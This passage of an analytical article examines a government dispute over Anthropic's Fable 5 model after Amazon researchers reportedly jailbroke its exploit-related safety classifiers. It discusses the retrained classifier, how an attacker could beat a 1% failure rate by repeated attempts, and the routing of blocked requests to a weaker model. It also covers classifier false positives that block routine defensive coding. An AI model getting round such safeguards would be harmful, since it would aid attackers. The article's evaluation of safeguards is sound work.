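Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that other models could reproduce the reported results and that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's tests support the first point but not the second. ExploitBench divides building an exploit into 16 steps. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for GPT-5.5.

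The letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what Amazon found, because Moussouris says the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. Techzine calls the jailbreak minor at most but admits that it knows very little about the specifics. Few public commentators can add anything to the accounts from Anthropic and Moussouris.

Moussouris also objects that the order would hurt defenders without slowing attackers, who can use foreign and open-weight models. Her objection is convincing if those models can do the same work, but weaker for the difficult exploits on which Mythos 5 has a large lead, though she expects many competitors to catch up within months.

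Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. No developer can rule out such jailbreaks, so a rule based only on their existence would stop nearly everyone. The administration counters that the abilities behind most models' guardrails are less dangerous than Fable 5's. That is a reason to hold Fable 5 to a stricter standard, but officials would still need to decide how much of the dangerous ability a jailbreak must release before they act.

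Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified. He told CyberScoop that such decisions need a transparent process and consistent standards, and he questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced this one. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to earlier disputes between the company and the administration.

### The retrained classifier

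Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information too general to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic does not report how many probes it used or how closely they copied Amazon's, so the 99% may not hold for reworded versions. The remaining 1% could also matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

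The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the patch can achieve. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit demonstration, so a user whose request goes to that model may get much the same answer. The patch improves security mainly if the technique would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 without its classifiers is far more capable than Opus 4.8. If the bypass was minor, as Anthropic argues, then the patch prevents little harm.

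Anthropic says the patch's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Moussouris replies in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to use the weaker model whenever the classifier blocks them. In June she had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The extra false positives support the second prediction, while whether the first holds depends on how the patch performs on new variants.

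The patch added false positives, but the increase may have been temporary. In September, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, before the patch. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic also narrowed Fable 5's separate biology classifier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the patch. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have made a public statement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes the phrase as CAISI's description but attributes the account to Anthropic. Even if the wording is accurate, it applies equally to the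 older safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, so it does not show how much the patch improved them.

### Who holds the missing evidence

| Open question | Evidence that could answer it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Pliny's answers break a constraint? | Full transcripts and records of which model answered | Pliny, and Anthropic if it kept the records |
| Was the exploit demonstration more than a patch test? | The code in Amazon's report | Amazon, Anthropic, the government and Moussouris |
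| Did other companies find separate jailbreaks? | Their reports to officials | The companies and the government |
| Does the patch stop new variants? | The test probes and a separate block rate for each type | Anthropic and perhaps CAISI |
| How many legitimate requests does the patch block? | Results from the old and new classifiers on the same coding requests | Anthropic |

Outsiders can partly investigate the last question without private records. Because users are notified when Fable 5 blocks a request, a tester can send it a fixed set of ordinary coding tasks and count the blocks. Only someone who ran the same tasks between 9 and 12 June could compare that count with the original classifier's.
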